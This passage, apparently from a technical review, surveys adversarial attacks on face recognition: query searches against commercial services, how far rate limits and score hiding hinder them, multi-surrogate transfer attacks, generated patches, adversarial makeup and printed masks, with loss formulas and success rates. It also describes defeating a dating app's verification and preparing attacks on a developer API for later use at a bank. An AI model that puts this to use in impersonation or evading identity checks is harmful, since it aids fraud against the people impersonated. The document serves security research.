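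The commercial test attacked Tencent's face verification service using ten LFW pairs, with up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which the team converted to a yes or no using a threshold of 90 that they chose themselves. The final images differed from the originals by about 13 levels, compared with about 33 for each of two older methods. A third older method produced no successful image within the query limit. Tencent's service was considerably harder to fool than ArcFace, although the choice of threshold may explain part of the difference.

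These attacks all used uploaded digital images, and the method would be difficult to adapt into something a person could wear. It spreads faint changes over the whole picture, and these would be lost in printing. It also starts from an image of the victim's face, and the physical equivalent would be a mask of that face.

### Rate limits, hidden scores and account checks

Services limit how fast customers can send images. Kaznacheev and colleagues collected several of these limits in 2025. Microsoft's Azure allowed 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. Amazon's limits ranged from 5 to 100 a second, depending on the operation and region. Commercial plans for Face++ started at about 3 a second. At 10 requests a second, sending 10,000 queries takes 1,000 seconds.

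| Queries | At 10 per second | At 20 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 134, the highest average in the 2016 Face++ test | 13 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 10,000, the limit in the Tencent test | 17 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 100,000, the limit in Dong and colleagues' laboratory tests | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3½ days |

Even at the slower rate, an attacker can make 10,000 queries overnight. A monthly quota can be more restrictive. The 50,000 free queries that Face++ offered in 2016 would have covered five searches of 10,000 queries each, or more than 370 searches of 134. Neither rate limits nor quotas affect attackers who query their own copy of a model, as was done to make the Gaussian Patch.

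A limit on failed logins is much stricter. About four in five candidates in the yes-or-no search fail, many because the system rejects them, so an account that locks after five rejections would stop the search almost at once. A service for software developers has no failed logins, since a rejection is one of the answers that customers pay for. If a bank used the same company's matcher, an attacker might be able to prepare the attack on the developer service and then need only a few attempts at the bank. That would depend on whether both used the same model and similar thresholds.

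Hiding scores removes the guidance that a score-based search needs. If Face++ had returned only the most probable name in 2016, f would have stayed at 50 until the impersonation succeeded. Rounding the scores would hinder the search less, because it would hide only small improvements. Dong and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed with only yes-or-no answers, but it needs thousands of queries instead of dozens or hundreds. Companies that sell matching services also have a reason to return scores, because customers need them to set their own thresholds.

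Verifying the identity of account holders makes it harder to get around a quota by opening multiple accounts. A company can also watch for long series of slightly altered copies of one face. Most query attacks produce such series because each image depends on the service's answers to earlier ones.

The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) submits a single batch of 100 face images, chosen in advance. It uses the similarity scores the service returns to generate a synthetic face that matches the target but looks like someone else. In digital tests on Amazon's CompareFaces service, over 93% of the generated faces passed the default threshold of 0.8, and up to 13.7% passed a threshold of 0.99.

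Kim and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of embeddings. They argue that the embeddings of people who share an attribute, such as being male, include a lower-dimensional sphere within the full one. If the full space has d dimensions and the smaller one has k, the point in the smaller space closest to an arbitrary target has an expected squared cosine similarity of k/d. For k = 128 and d = 512, the similarity is about √(128/512) = 0.5, or 60 degrees. They put typical thresholds at up to 70 degrees, a similarity of 0.34, so a face can look male and still match a particular woman. The attacker uses the 100 scores to estimate where the target lies relative to 100 known faces, and a generator turns that position into a picture.

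Rate limits hardly hinder the attack, since 100 comparisons take only five minutes at 20 requests a minute. The attack also doesn't submit a series of adapted images that a service could detect. Returning only yes or no would probably stop this form of the attack, which depends on the scores.

The team also made fake profile pictures from their own selfies and registered them with a popular dating app. The app compared each picture with a live view of the person and awarded its verification badge, even though the picture and the person differed in attributes such as gender. The researchers wore no disguise but had chosen the reference picture themselves, as an attacker does with a morphed passport. The check failed because its matcher had the same weakness.

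### Computing one pattern against several models

Transfer attacks need no queries, but a pattern computed on one surrogate often exploits peculiarities of that network alone. The usual remedy is to average the loss over several surrogates. With K surrogates, an impersonator looks for the pattern p that minimises

L(p) = (1/K) · Σ E[ 1 − cos( f_k(τ(x_p)), f_k(y) ) ], summing over k = 1 to K

where x_p is the attacker's photograph with the pattern, y the target's photograph, f_k the embedding from surrogate k, and τ a random variation of the image, as in expectation over transformation.

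Suppose one change to the pattern raises the similarity by 0.4 on the first of two surrogates and has no effect on the second, while another raises it by 0.3 on both. The first change works better against the first surrogate alone, but the second raises the average more, by 0.3 instead of 0.2. A change that works on two networks is also more likely to work on a third. Similarly, the random variation favours changes that work on many versions of the image.

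Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Sibling-Attack*, measured how much a second surrogate helps. For each of 1,000 LFW pairs, they digitally altered one person's whole face to try to impersonate the other. The surrogates were FaceNet and two networks from the ArcFace paper, IR152 and IRSE50.

| Surrogates | Success on Face++ | Success on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| IR152 | 43.4% | 13.1% |
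| IRSE50 | 56.5% | 14.2% |
| IR152 and FaceNet | 46.7% | 19.1% |
| IRSE50 and FaceNet | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| IR152 and IRSE50 | 60.4% | 36.5% |

Combining IR152 and IRSE50 as surrogates more than doubled the success rate on Microsoft's service, but added only four points to the better single result on Face++. Attacks built on FaceNet alone transferred poorly, and adding it to either of the other models helped little. The choice of surrogates therefore matters at least as much as their number.

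### Patches made by a face generator

An attacker can change the pixels in a patch by large amounts, but Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, found that this freedom can make the patch transfer less well to other models. They computed patches shaped like eyeglass frames against ArcFace and tested them on two other matchers, using 200 LFW pairs. As they raised the maximum change per pixel, success increased, peaked at around 40 brightness levels out of 255, and then fell. Beyond the peak, the patches were increasingly fitted to ArcFace's peculiarities.

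The team therefore stopped adjusting pixels directly. They used StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces, and searched for the internal code s that minimised the loss when the program cut the patch out of the generated face h(s). With the mask notation from earlier, the attacked image is

(1 − M) · x + M · h(s)

Every patch then consists of facial features, such as eyebrows and eyelids. Matchers trained on different photographs all learn to respond to these features, so a patch that shifts one matcher's score is more likely to shift another's.

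To test this explanation, the team replaced the generator with one trained on car images. The new patches still impersonated the target in 98.5% of 400 CelebA-HQ pairs on ArcFace, the surrogate, but in only 10% to 11% on the other two matchers. The face generator's patches had succeeded in 58% and 46% on those two. To transfer well to other matchers, the patch therefore has to look like part of a face, and restricting the search is not enough.

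The tests on Face++ and Aliyun, a service of the Chinese company Alibaba, were digital and used 400 pairs for each combination of aim and photo collection. The ranges below cover the two collections, CelebA-HQ and LFW, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

| Patch in the shape of glasses | Dodging, Face++ | Dodging, Aliyun | Impersonation, Face++ | Impersonation, Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels adjusted directly, with input variation | 16% | 59–74% | 8–19% | 2–7% |
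| Made by the face generator | 75–80% | 99% | 21–34% | 10–17% |
| Target's own eye region, pasted in | not tested | not tested | 18–24% | 3–9% |

The generator improved dodging most, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the directly adjusted patches could change each pixel by at most 40 levels, while the generated ones could replace the skin and eyebrows. For impersonation on Face++, the generated patches were only 3 to 10 points better than pasting in the same part of the target's photograph, which requires no computation. Aliyun was easier to dodge than Face++ and harder to impersonate someone on, as one would expect from a stricter threshold.

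One volunteer then wore printed glasses to impersonate three people. The team scored 100 video frames for each target using only the local matchers CosFace and FaceNet, so the test provides no evidence about either commercial service. Mean similarity to the targets ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. The generated patches scored higher than directly adjusted ones in five of the six comparisons, but the paper gives no success rates for them.

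### Adding a second task

Sibling-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses two surrogate models, one for face recognition and one for attribute recognition, which predicts characteristics of a face, such as those of the eyes or nose. The two tasks rely on related features, so a change that affects both models should depend less on the details of either one.

The two networks share their early layers and then split into branches. The program takes several steps against one branch, then uses the images from those steps to compute a combined change against the other. Combining the steps keeps progress on one task from repeatedly undoing progress on the other. On LFW, averaging the losses for the two tasks gave a 69.8% success rate on Face++. Sharing layers raised it to 77.4%, alternating between branches to 95.5%, and combining the steps to 96.1%.

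The tests used digital uploads, with 1,000 pairs per collection. On Face++ with CelebA-HQ, the full method's impersonation rate was 86.5%, compared with 58.1% for the best competing method. On Microsoft's service, its rate was 34.5% with CelebA-HQ and 59.3% with LFW. The attack could change every pixel of the face by up to 40 levels, five times the limit in the digital tests by Tong and colleagues, so the changes may have been visible.

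Patterns confined to wearable areas did far worse. Li and colleagues computed the AdvHat sticker and the 2016 eyeglass frames on two surrogate models, then added them to the photographs digitally. These patterns succeeded in at most 4.7% of pairs on Face++ and 0.1% on Microsoft's service. The generator-based patch of Xiao and colleagues had a success rate of 47% to 54% on Face++ with CelebA-HQ, but only 14% to 15% with LFW, and no more than 6.4% on Microsoft's service. Printing and wearing the patterns would probably have lowered these rates further.

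### Retests in 2026

Laboratory tests can also give a misleading idea of how a service will respond. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods that alter photographs before people post them online, mostly to protect privacy. Researchers usually tested these methods by shrinking the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the size the matcher accepts. A real service aligns the face first, so its matcher receives a different image than in the laboratory.

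The difference between predicted and actual rates is large for faint, fine-grained changes. For one standard transfer attack on Face++, the laboratory procedure predicted a dodging rate of 72.0%, but the actual rate was 13.1%. A simulation with proper alignment predicted 13.0%. On Amazon Rekognition, the predicted rates were 100% and 72%, but the actual rates were 18% and 8%.

In a local test with 200 photographs, shifting the software's image sampling points by half an output pixel cut that attack's success on IR152 from 66% to 10.5%. A smoother attack lost at most 3.5 points on any matcher. Wearable attacks probably lose less in this way, because patterns designed for printing are already smooth and AdvHat's program aligned the face after adding the sticker. Digital attacks can still work on the services. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the calculation of two attacks,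 the attacks' dodging rates on Face++ rose by 27 and 43 points.

The common procedure can also understate an attack's success. TIP-IM, a 2021 method whose own tests used aligned faces, succeeded in 17.8% of cases under that procedure and 42.9% with alignment, with 300 photographs per matcher.

Thresholds were a second source of error. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four values, and no paper explains where they came from. They were supposed to accept 1% of strangers but accepted 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs, which makes impersonation look easier than it is. In the team's own runs of two published impersonation methods, correcting the thresholds cut the success rates from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. The value for FaceNet in that table is 0.409, which is higher than any mean score in Xiao and colleagues' worn test, although versions of FaceNet differ.

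At the setting that Face++ documents as one false match in 1,000, the service accepted about five of 300 unaltered pairs of different people (1.7%), though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Li and colleagues had used the setting with the same label in 2023. If the false match rate was as high then, their results of 86.5% and 96.1% were for an easier target than the label suggests.

*Flux-Guard* (2026) reports digital impersonation on Face++ and Aliyun as average confidence scores, which don't show how many images would pass a given threshold. An average of 70 could mean that every image scored 70, or that half scored 95 and half 45. At a threshold of 75, the success rate would be zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

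Researchers can no longer repeat most of the older tests exactly, because the papers name the services but not the model versions, and companies can replace a model without changing the service's name. The 2016 test targeted a system that Sharif and colleagues had trained on Face++ to recognize ten people, while the 2026 tests used Face++'s service for comparing two photographs. Neither 2026 test included Microsoft's service, so there are no recent results to compare with Sibling-Attack's figures for it. Kim and colleagues reported success on a Tencent service in 2025, but they used a different method, so their result does not show whether the 2019 search would still work.

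## Adversarial makeup, from 2019

Most of the attacks on commercial services altered an image file, which doesn't help someone standing in front of a camera. From 2019, researchers tried to apply computed changes to the face itself with cosmetics. People wear makeup every day, so a guard has little reason to question it unless it looks as odd as CV Dazzle did. It also follows the shape of the nose and cheeks, where a paper sticker would bend or lift. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* that staff often ask people to take off hats and glasses for identification, while makeup stays on.

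Makeup is less precise than printing. A printer can place thousands of small dots in many colours, while someone with a brush has only a few colours, leaves soft edges and never puts a stroke in exactly the same place twice. A makeup attack therefore has to work with broad areas of colour.

Zhu, Lu and Chiang made the first attempt at adversarial makeup in *Generating Adversarial Examples By Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019), using digital images. Their system added makeup to photographs of bare faces and hid the attack in the made-up areas. According to Guetta and colleagues, the hidden attack was still digital noise, which would be very difficult to reproduce on skin.

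### Eye shadow from a generator

In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) generated eye shadow for impersonation. They chose the eyes because eye makeup is common and matchers rely heavily on that part of the face. A generator adds eye shadow to the eye region of the attacker's photograph, and a discriminator compares the result with real eye makeup.

Pasting this region back into the photograph leaves a visible border, so the program adds three blending losses. One of them compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, written ∇:

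L = ‖ (1 − M) · ∇x + M · ∇g − ∇x′ ‖²

Here x is the original photograph, g the generated eye region, x′ the finished picture and M the mask over the eyes. A jump in colour at the border appears in ∇x′ but not in the other terms, so it raises the loss. The program can remove the jump by shifting the eye shadow's colours while keeping its details. The other two losses use an ordinary image network to keep the content of the eye region close to the original and to match its colours and textures to the rest of the face.

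The attack loss is one minus the cosine similarity to the target. Averaging it over several surrogates can still produce makeup that fits only those surrogates, so Yin and colleagues used meta-learning, which rehearses transfer during training. In each round the program sets one of its three surrogates aside and takes a trial step against each of the other two:

θᵢ = θ − α · ∇Tᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the generator's weights, α for the step size and Tᵢ for the attack loss on surrogate i. It then measures the loss of the trial generator θᵢ on the surrogate it set aside. The real update lowers both losses together. A step that exploits a peculiarity of one surrogate does little against the model set aside, so training favours changes that work on both.

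The digital tests used 1,000 pairs from LFW and 1,000 from a collection of makeup photographs. Each of four matchers in turn served as the hidden target, with the other three as surrogates. *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) later retested the method on the same makeup collection, using 332 images and four targets.

| Hidden matcher | LFW, 2021 | Makeup photographs, 2021 | Makeup photographs, 2024 retest | Unaltered faces, 2024 retest |
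|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 7.6% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| IRSE50 | 17.2% | 59.1% | 29.6% | 2.7% |
| FaceNet | 6.0% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| MobileFace | 22.0% | 63.7% | 22.4% | 5.1% |

In the retest, the eye shadow had almost no effect on FaceNet. Sun and colleagues used different targets and scored each image against a photograph of the target other than the one used to compute the makeup. Yin and colleagues appear to have used the same photograph for both, which makes the attack easier. The thresholds also seem to be the four widely copied values that Parlayıcı and colleagues found to accept more than the nominal 1% of strangers.

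Meta-learning itself contributed little. Compared with simply averaging over the surrogates, it raised success by between 0.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

In the physical test, 20 people wore the eye shadow as a temporary tattoo and tried to impersonate 20 randomly chosen targets on Face++ and Microsoft's service. The tattoo did better than the AdvHat sticker and the 2016 frames, but Yin and colleagues give the results only as curves over a range of thresholds. A tattoo reproduces a computed pattern much more faithfully than a brush can, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would work with makeup applied by hand.

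### Allowing for an unsteady hand

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application*, built the errors of hand application into the calculation. Their generator covers the whole face with makeup, and the program blurs the picture before the network under attack sees it. For the blurred picture x, a dodger minimises

L = max( Z_own(x) − Z_other(x), −5 )

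where Z_own is the network's score for the wearer and Z_other the highest score for anyone else. The loss falls until somebody else leads by five points. Because the blur has already softened every edge, makeup that depends on a sharp line cannot lower it.

The target was a white-box network trained to tell eight laboratory colleagues apart. In one example where a person wore the makeup, the network never recognised the wearer and mistook them for one particular colleague in 34% of video frames. Some attempts at impersonation failed. The overall success rate is unclear because the paper's text gives 84% as the success rate when the makeup was worn, while a caption gives it as the share of frames in which the network correctly recognised the attacker.

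### Natural makeup in a corridor

Guetta and colleagues did not compute a pattern at all. Their program works out which parts of the face matter most to a surrogate, FaceNet, and a person then adds ordinary makeup there. To find these parts, the program uses three photographs: the one to be made up, a, another of the same person, p, and one of a stranger, n. With f for the embedding, it calculates

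L = max( 0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.8 )

This number falls as the attacker's embedding moves away from that of another photograph of the attacker and towards the stranger's. The program calculates how strongly each pixel affects the number and displays the result as a heatmap.

The researchers then opened the photograph in a virtual makeup program and applied makeup to the most important area. They used only everyday colours and techniques, such as contouring, blush and reshaping the eyebrows. If FaceNet still recognised the face, they made a new heatmap and added more makeup, repeating this until recognition failed. A makeup artist copied the finished design onto the participant.

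Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 took part. The target was ArcFace, whose gallery held two photographs of each participant and everyone in LFW. For comparison, the team also designed random makeup for each person. It was about as strong as the computed makeup or stronger, averaging 2.85 on a measure of colourfulness, compared with 2.64 for the computed makeup. In the digital test, ArcFace recognised all 20 people in random makeup and none in computed makeup.

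Each participant then walked down a corridor three times, once in each condition, past two cameras with different angles and lighting. The table gives the share of frames with a detected face in which ArcFace recognised the participant, averaged over participants.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| 10 men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
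| All 20 | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

ArcFace did not recognise 12 of the 20 people in any frame when they wore the computed makeup, and the highest recognition rate for any person was 5.22%. The system raised an alarm only after recognising a person in seven frames, and nobody wearing the computed makeup triggered it.

This is much stronger evidence than a few posed photographs, but the test conditions made evasion somewhat easier. The system failed to recognise participants in more than half of the frames even when they wore no makeup. Guetta and colleagues give the threshold as 0.42 in cosine distance, which normally means one minus the similarity. If so, a match needed a similarity of at least 0.58, and a high similarity threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition. Each participant also walked only once per condition, so neighbouring frames shared the same makeup and much the same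 light.

The makeup attack transferred from FaceNet to ArcFace, although Li and colleagues later found that impersonation attacks computed on FaceNet alone transferred poorly. In the makeup attack, FaceNet only determined where the makeup went and when to stop. The design contained no fine pattern fitted to FaceNet's weights, and someone evading recognition doesn't need to be mistaken for a particular person.

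### Searching a face generator for a new look

In 2023 An, Yao and colleagues returned to impersonation in *ImU*, with a method that covers the whole face and accounts for several camera angles. It uses StyleGAN, a face generator also used to make some morphs. Changing StyleGAN's internal representation of a face can change its eyebrows, skin colour or eyeliner.

The program first finds codes from which the generator reproduces photographs of the attacker in different poses. This is difficult because codes for two poses of the same person may have little in common. An and colleagues found that random noise at the coarsest layer determines the pose in a StyleGAN trained on unaligned faces. They therefore pick noise that gives roughly the right head angle and use the code for the rest of the face.

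The program then searches for a single change, d, to add to all the codes. It minimises the total attack loss over the pictures G(wᵢ + d, nᵢ), where G is the generator, wᵢ is the code for photograph i and nᵢ is its noise. Separate changes for each photograph would produce different makeup for each pose, which nobody could wear. The program also has to limit d so that the faces look natural. Some coordinates of the code normally vary much more than others, so a shift of 10 could be trivial in one and extreme in another. When An and colleagues limited only the overall size of the change, some faces came out green. They got more natural results by limiting each coordinate to a multiple of its usual variation, measured on 100,000 sampled codes.

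In digital tests with 12 attackers and full access to the network, attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time when the target was among the 20 people the network already scored as most similar to the attacker. Across all targets, the success rate averaged about 44%, slightly below the 51% for eyeglass frames. Choosing an easy target therefore matters as much as it did with the 2016 frames.

Cosmetology students applied the makeup for the physical tests. They worked from the original picture, the generated picture and an image of the difference between them. They then photographed the attacker and adjusted the makeup until the real difference resembled the computed one. This is a practical way to correct errors in applying makeup by hand, though it requires skill and several attempts.

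A network that recognises about 2,600 celebrities identified an attacker wearing makeup as the chosen actor in all four photographs, with confidence between 0.83 and 0.99. In the same comparison, printed frames failed in every photograph. An and colleagues also trained a classifier on the commercial service Clarifai to recognise eight people. An attacker's bare face scored below 0.04 for the target, and four photographs of the attacker in makeup scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

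The results from people wearing the makeup consist of four such examples with four photographs each. They show that hand-applied makeup can achieve impersonation, but they are too few to give a reliable success rate. High confidence is also easier to reach with a classifier that covers only eight people, as it was with the ten-person network in 2016.

### Diffusion-generated makeup

Later methods replaced the older generators with diffusion models, mainly to protect photographs that people post online. Sun and colleagues' DiffAM copies the makeup from a reference portrait. It first removes the makeup from that portrait, which gives a matched pair of images, y with makeup and ŷ without. CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space, turns each picture into a list of numbers, E. For the user's photograph x and the new version x′, the program minimises

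1 − cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(y) − E(ŷ) )

so that the user's face changes in the same direction as the reference face did. A second loss matches the colours of the makeup, and a third averages the impersonation loss over three surrogates.

In digital tests on 1,332 photographs, DiffAM's impersonation rate averaged 77.88% across four hidden matchers, compared with 14.72% for Adv-Makeup. Unaltered photographs matched the target in 4.61% of cases. But DiffAM could change the whole face, while Adv-Makeup changed only the eye shadow. For Face++ and Aliyun, Sun and colleagues report only confidence scores, which averaged about 70 and 50 out of 100.

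*MASQUE* (Kwon, 2025) is designed for dodging. The user describes the makeup in words, and the program guides the result with other photographs of the same person instead of photographs of a target. Kwon argues that earlier makeup methods are weak at dodging because they were designed for impersonation, and that copying a real person's identity exposes that person to abuse. *Flux-Guard* (2026) still describes diffusion-based makeup as having limited transfer to hidden models, and says some of the styles are conspicuous. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which uses text to guide a diffusion model towards impersonation, says that relying on large makeup collections introduces demographic bias.

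No one wore DiffAM's makeup in its tests, and *Adv-TGD* defines success as the share of generated images that match the target. Generated images can contain shading and small facial changes that no cosmetic would reproduce. The main recent test on skin, *Adversarial Camouflage*, instead used face paint, applied by hand to 20 people in 5 to 10 minutes per pattern.

### Why random makeup is a necessary control

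Dodging has a much higher baseline success rate than impersonation, which can make makeup seem far more effective for dodging. If every unrecognised frame counts as a success, the participants in the corridor dodged ArcFace 52% of the time with bare faces and 66% in random makeup. Reporting only the second figure could make ordinary cosmetics look like a fairly effective attack. In the impersonation tests by Sun and colleagues, unaltered faces succeeded less than 5% of the time.

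*Benign Adversarial Attack* (2021) found that digital makeup occasionally misled matchers even without an attack, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. A dodging test therefore has to compare computed makeup with both a bare face and other makeup of similar strength.

In the corridor, the recognition rate was 46 percentage points lower with computed makeup than with bare faces. Random makeup alone lowered it by 14 points. The effect of random makeup varied widely between people. One woman's rate dropped from 35% to 4%, while ArcFace recognised three other participants slightly more often in random makeup than without any.

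The remaining 32 points may not all be due to the heatmap. Guetta and colleagues kept adding computed makeup until FaceNet failed, but did not select the random designs this way. Comparing against random makeup that had also fooled FaceNet would have separated the benefit of choosing the right areas from the benefit of repeated testing.

An and colleagues compared their made-up attackers with bare faces and, in the celebrity tests, with printed frames, but reported no comparison with unrelated makeup. Their classifiers had to choose among the enrolled people, so a strong change in skin colour and eyebrows could have led them to pick a different person even without a computed design. Unrelated makeup would be less likely to produce high confidence for one chosen person in four poses, but only a direct comparison could show how much less likely.

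## Cloth masks and 3D-printed masks, from 2020

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic made face masks common, and several countries required them in public. A mask covers much more of the face than eye shadow or glasses, and a printer can put almost any pattern on it. Researchers first computed patterns for cloth masks, and later for rigid pieces 3D-printed to fit the attacker's face.

### Matchers for covered faces

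Ordinary masks already caused problems for face recognition. In July 2020, NIST reported that even the best of 89 commercial algorithms from before the pandemic had error rates of 5% to 50% when comparing a masked face with an unmasked photograph of the same person. That November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported results for 65 newer algorithms, tested on border photographs with digitally added masks. At a threshold of one false match in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces tenfold, but other algorithms that did well on bare faces still rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones.

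The usual remedy is to rely on the upper face. Ngan and colleagues outline a system that checks each photograph for a mask. It computes one template for the whole face and another for the eye region from an unmasked photograph, and compares only the eye regions if either photograph shows a mask. This approach could improve accuracy greatly. In *Biometrics in the Time of Pandemic* (2022), a network was 63.00% accurate on people in masks, but 99.34% accurate when the researchers trained and tested it on the eye region alone.

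Other researchers kept the whole image as input. Neto, Boutros and colleagues (2021), in *My Eyes Are Up Here*, changed a matcher's training to make it focus on the uncovered part of the face. *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition* (2021) describes an addition to an existing matcher that avoids retraining it. Apple's *Set up Face ID on iPhone* describes an optional setting that analyses the area around the eyes when the owner wears a mask, and notes that Face ID is most accurate without this setting.

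Enrolling people while they wear masks creates a different weakness. When both photographs showed masked faces, most of the algorithms that Ngan and colleagues tested wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often as with unmasked faces at the same threshold. An impersonator might therefore fool such a system with a mask that has no computed pattern.

### A large surface that drew no notice

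*PLGSA-Transformer* (2026), a paper on matching the eye region, estimates that masks hide 40% to 60% of the facial area that conventional matchers depend on. The 2016 eyeglass frames covered about 6.5% of the image. A mask's larger area particularly helps universal patterns, as in the simulations by Tong and colleagues.

A conventional matcher processes printed cloth like any other part of the face, so the pattern affects the embedding. A matcher that uses only the eye region would ignore most of the pattern. Adapting matchers to masks could therefore also weaken these attacks, though a pattern might still interfere with earlier steps. Ngan and colleagues tested only single-colour masks and warn that patterned ones might make software locate the face less accurately.

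### Fitting a pattern to any face

In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues computed a universal dodging pattern, a single design meant to keep any wearer from being recognized. Their program had to predict how the mask would look on many faces at many angles, so it could not paste a flat rectangle over the mouth, which would look wrong on a turned head.

The program therefore uses a UV position map, which flattens the surface of a face into an image, as an atlas flattens the globe. Each point on the map always represents the same part of the face, such as the tip of the nose, and stores that part's 3D coordinates.

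For each photograph, the program finds the facial landmarks and uses them to lay the mask over the nose, mouth and chin. A neural network estimates the 3D shape of the face, which the program uses to transfer the face and the mask to the flat map. It then shifts and rotates the mask slightly at random, as if it were worn crookedly, and varies its contrast, brightness and noise. Finally, it combines the mask with the face and converts the result back into an ordinary picture at the original angle.

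All these steps are differentiable, so the program can calculate how each pixel of the mask affects the matcher's score and adjust the pixels accordingly. Zolfi and colleagues did not simulate folds in the cloth, because a mask on a face keeps its shape much better than a T-shirt does.

The program starts with a white mask, 112 pixels wide and 60 high, and minimises

L(M) = E[ (1/K) · Σ ( cos( f_k(R(M, x)), e_k ) + 1 ) / 2 ] + 0.1 · TV(M), summing over k = 1 to K

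where R(M, x) is photograph x with mask M on the face, f_k the embedding from surrogate k, e_k that model's reference embedding of the same person, and TV the mask's total variation. E is the average over photographs and random changes. Adding 1 to the cosine and halving it gives a number between 0 and 1, the same range as the total variation term.

The training photographs showed 50 men and 50 women, with five pictures of each person. A change that exploits one person's features does little for the other 99, so the search favours patterns that work on everyone. Similarly, averaging over several matchers favours patterns that transfer to other matchers.

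In digital tests on 200 other people, a universal mask computed on a 100-layer ArcFace model lowered the mean similarity on that model from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks computed separately for each person lowered it by only about 0.1 more. The universal mask also lowered the mean to 0.17 on a 50-layer ArcFace model, 0.18 on a 34-layer one, and 0.28 on an 18-layer one. All nine models in the study had the same basic network design, so these results probably overstate how well the mask would transfer to an unrelated commercial matcher.

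The finished patterns resemble the lower half of a man's face, even when the program trained only on photographs of women. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a bias in the matchers.

### Thirty people in a corridor

For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the pattern on a white fabric mask and on paper cut to the same shape. Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked along a corridor seven times in view of a surveillance camera, once with a bare face and once with each of six masks. The team had computed the pattern using the same ArcFace model that matched the faces in this test, so this was a white-box attack.

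Two choices made dodging harder. The match threshold was only 0.38, which gave a false match rate of 1% on digitally masked faces. Each reference embedding combined two photographs of the participant with copies to which a plain mask had been digitally added. In an earlier digital test on 100 people, including masked copies had raised the similarity between faces in plain masks and their references from about 0.4 to 0.55.

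The table gives the share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant.

| Worn on the face | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Mask in random colours | 54.76% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask showing a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask showing a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

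Random colours had no more effect than plain blue. The 69-point drop between the bare face and the fabric mask divides into three similar parts. A plain blue mask accounts for 22 points, printing a woman's lower face on the mask adds 25, and the computed pattern adds the last 23. Much of the effect therefore comes from printing somebody else's mouth and nose on the mask, which takes no computation.

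The computed pattern had a much larger effect on alarms. The system raised an alarm only after recognising a person in 7 frames out of a window of 10. The fabric mask kept 29 of the 30 participants from triggering one, while none of the control masks did so for more than 5. A person recognised in 30% of frames overall can still trigger an alarm if most frames match during a short stretch of the walk.

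One of the 30 people was identified, so a 95% confidence interval for the identification rate runs from almost zero to about 17%. The test was also limited to one corridor, which each person walked once per mask. The masks had a similar effect when the team compared the recorded faces using other models, but none of these models was designed for masked faces.

As a countermeasure, Zolfi and colleagues digitally replaced the patterned mask in the video frames with a plain blue one. The recognition rate rose from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for a real blue mask. The uncovered part of the face was therefore still recognisable in most frames, and the pattern had caused most of the failures. Using only the eye region for matching should help in a similar way. However, *PrivacyMask* presents a printed mask intended to defeat matchers already optimised for covered faces, so adapting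 the matcher may not be enough.

*Masked Faces with Faced Masks* (2022) puts computed face patterns on masks to mislead both the matcher and a mask detector. This could undermine the system Ngan and colleagues sketched, because it would compare whole faces if the detector missed a mask. In a physical test where the attacker had full access to the matcher, the matcher identified none of the faces correctly, and the detector found a mask in only 10% of the images. Pandemic restrictions prevented the researchers from recruiting volunteers to wear the masks.

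### Printed masks for impersonation

Other researchers designed masks for impersonation. *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization* (2023) argues that masks with computed noise look unlike anything people normally wear. Its method, SASMask, searches for a natural-looking style that makes the wearer look more like the target to the recognition system. According to Wei and colleagues, it uses continuous relaxation, which turns a choice between separate options into a gradual adjustment.

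Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *RSTAM*, used the word "mask" for a printed piece around the eyes, the area that a cloth mask leaves uncovered. Their program begins by pasting the target's eye region onto the attacker's photograph and then adjusts the pixels over 2,000 rounds. In each round, it applies a random similarity transformation, which shifts, rotates and resizes the whole picture before the matcher processes it. A point (x, y) moves to

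x′ = s · (x · cos θ + y · sin θ) + t_x

y′ = s · (−x · sin θ + y · cos θ) + t_y

where s is the change in size, θ the rotation, and t_x and t_y the shifts. A single setting, β, limits all four. At the value the team used, 0.2, the picture can shift by up to 20% of its width or height, rotate by up to 18 degrees, and shrink or grow by up to 20%.

The transformation keeps the proportions of the face but moves its features to different pixels. Like the random variations in earlier attacks, this favours changes that are more likely to work on other matchers.

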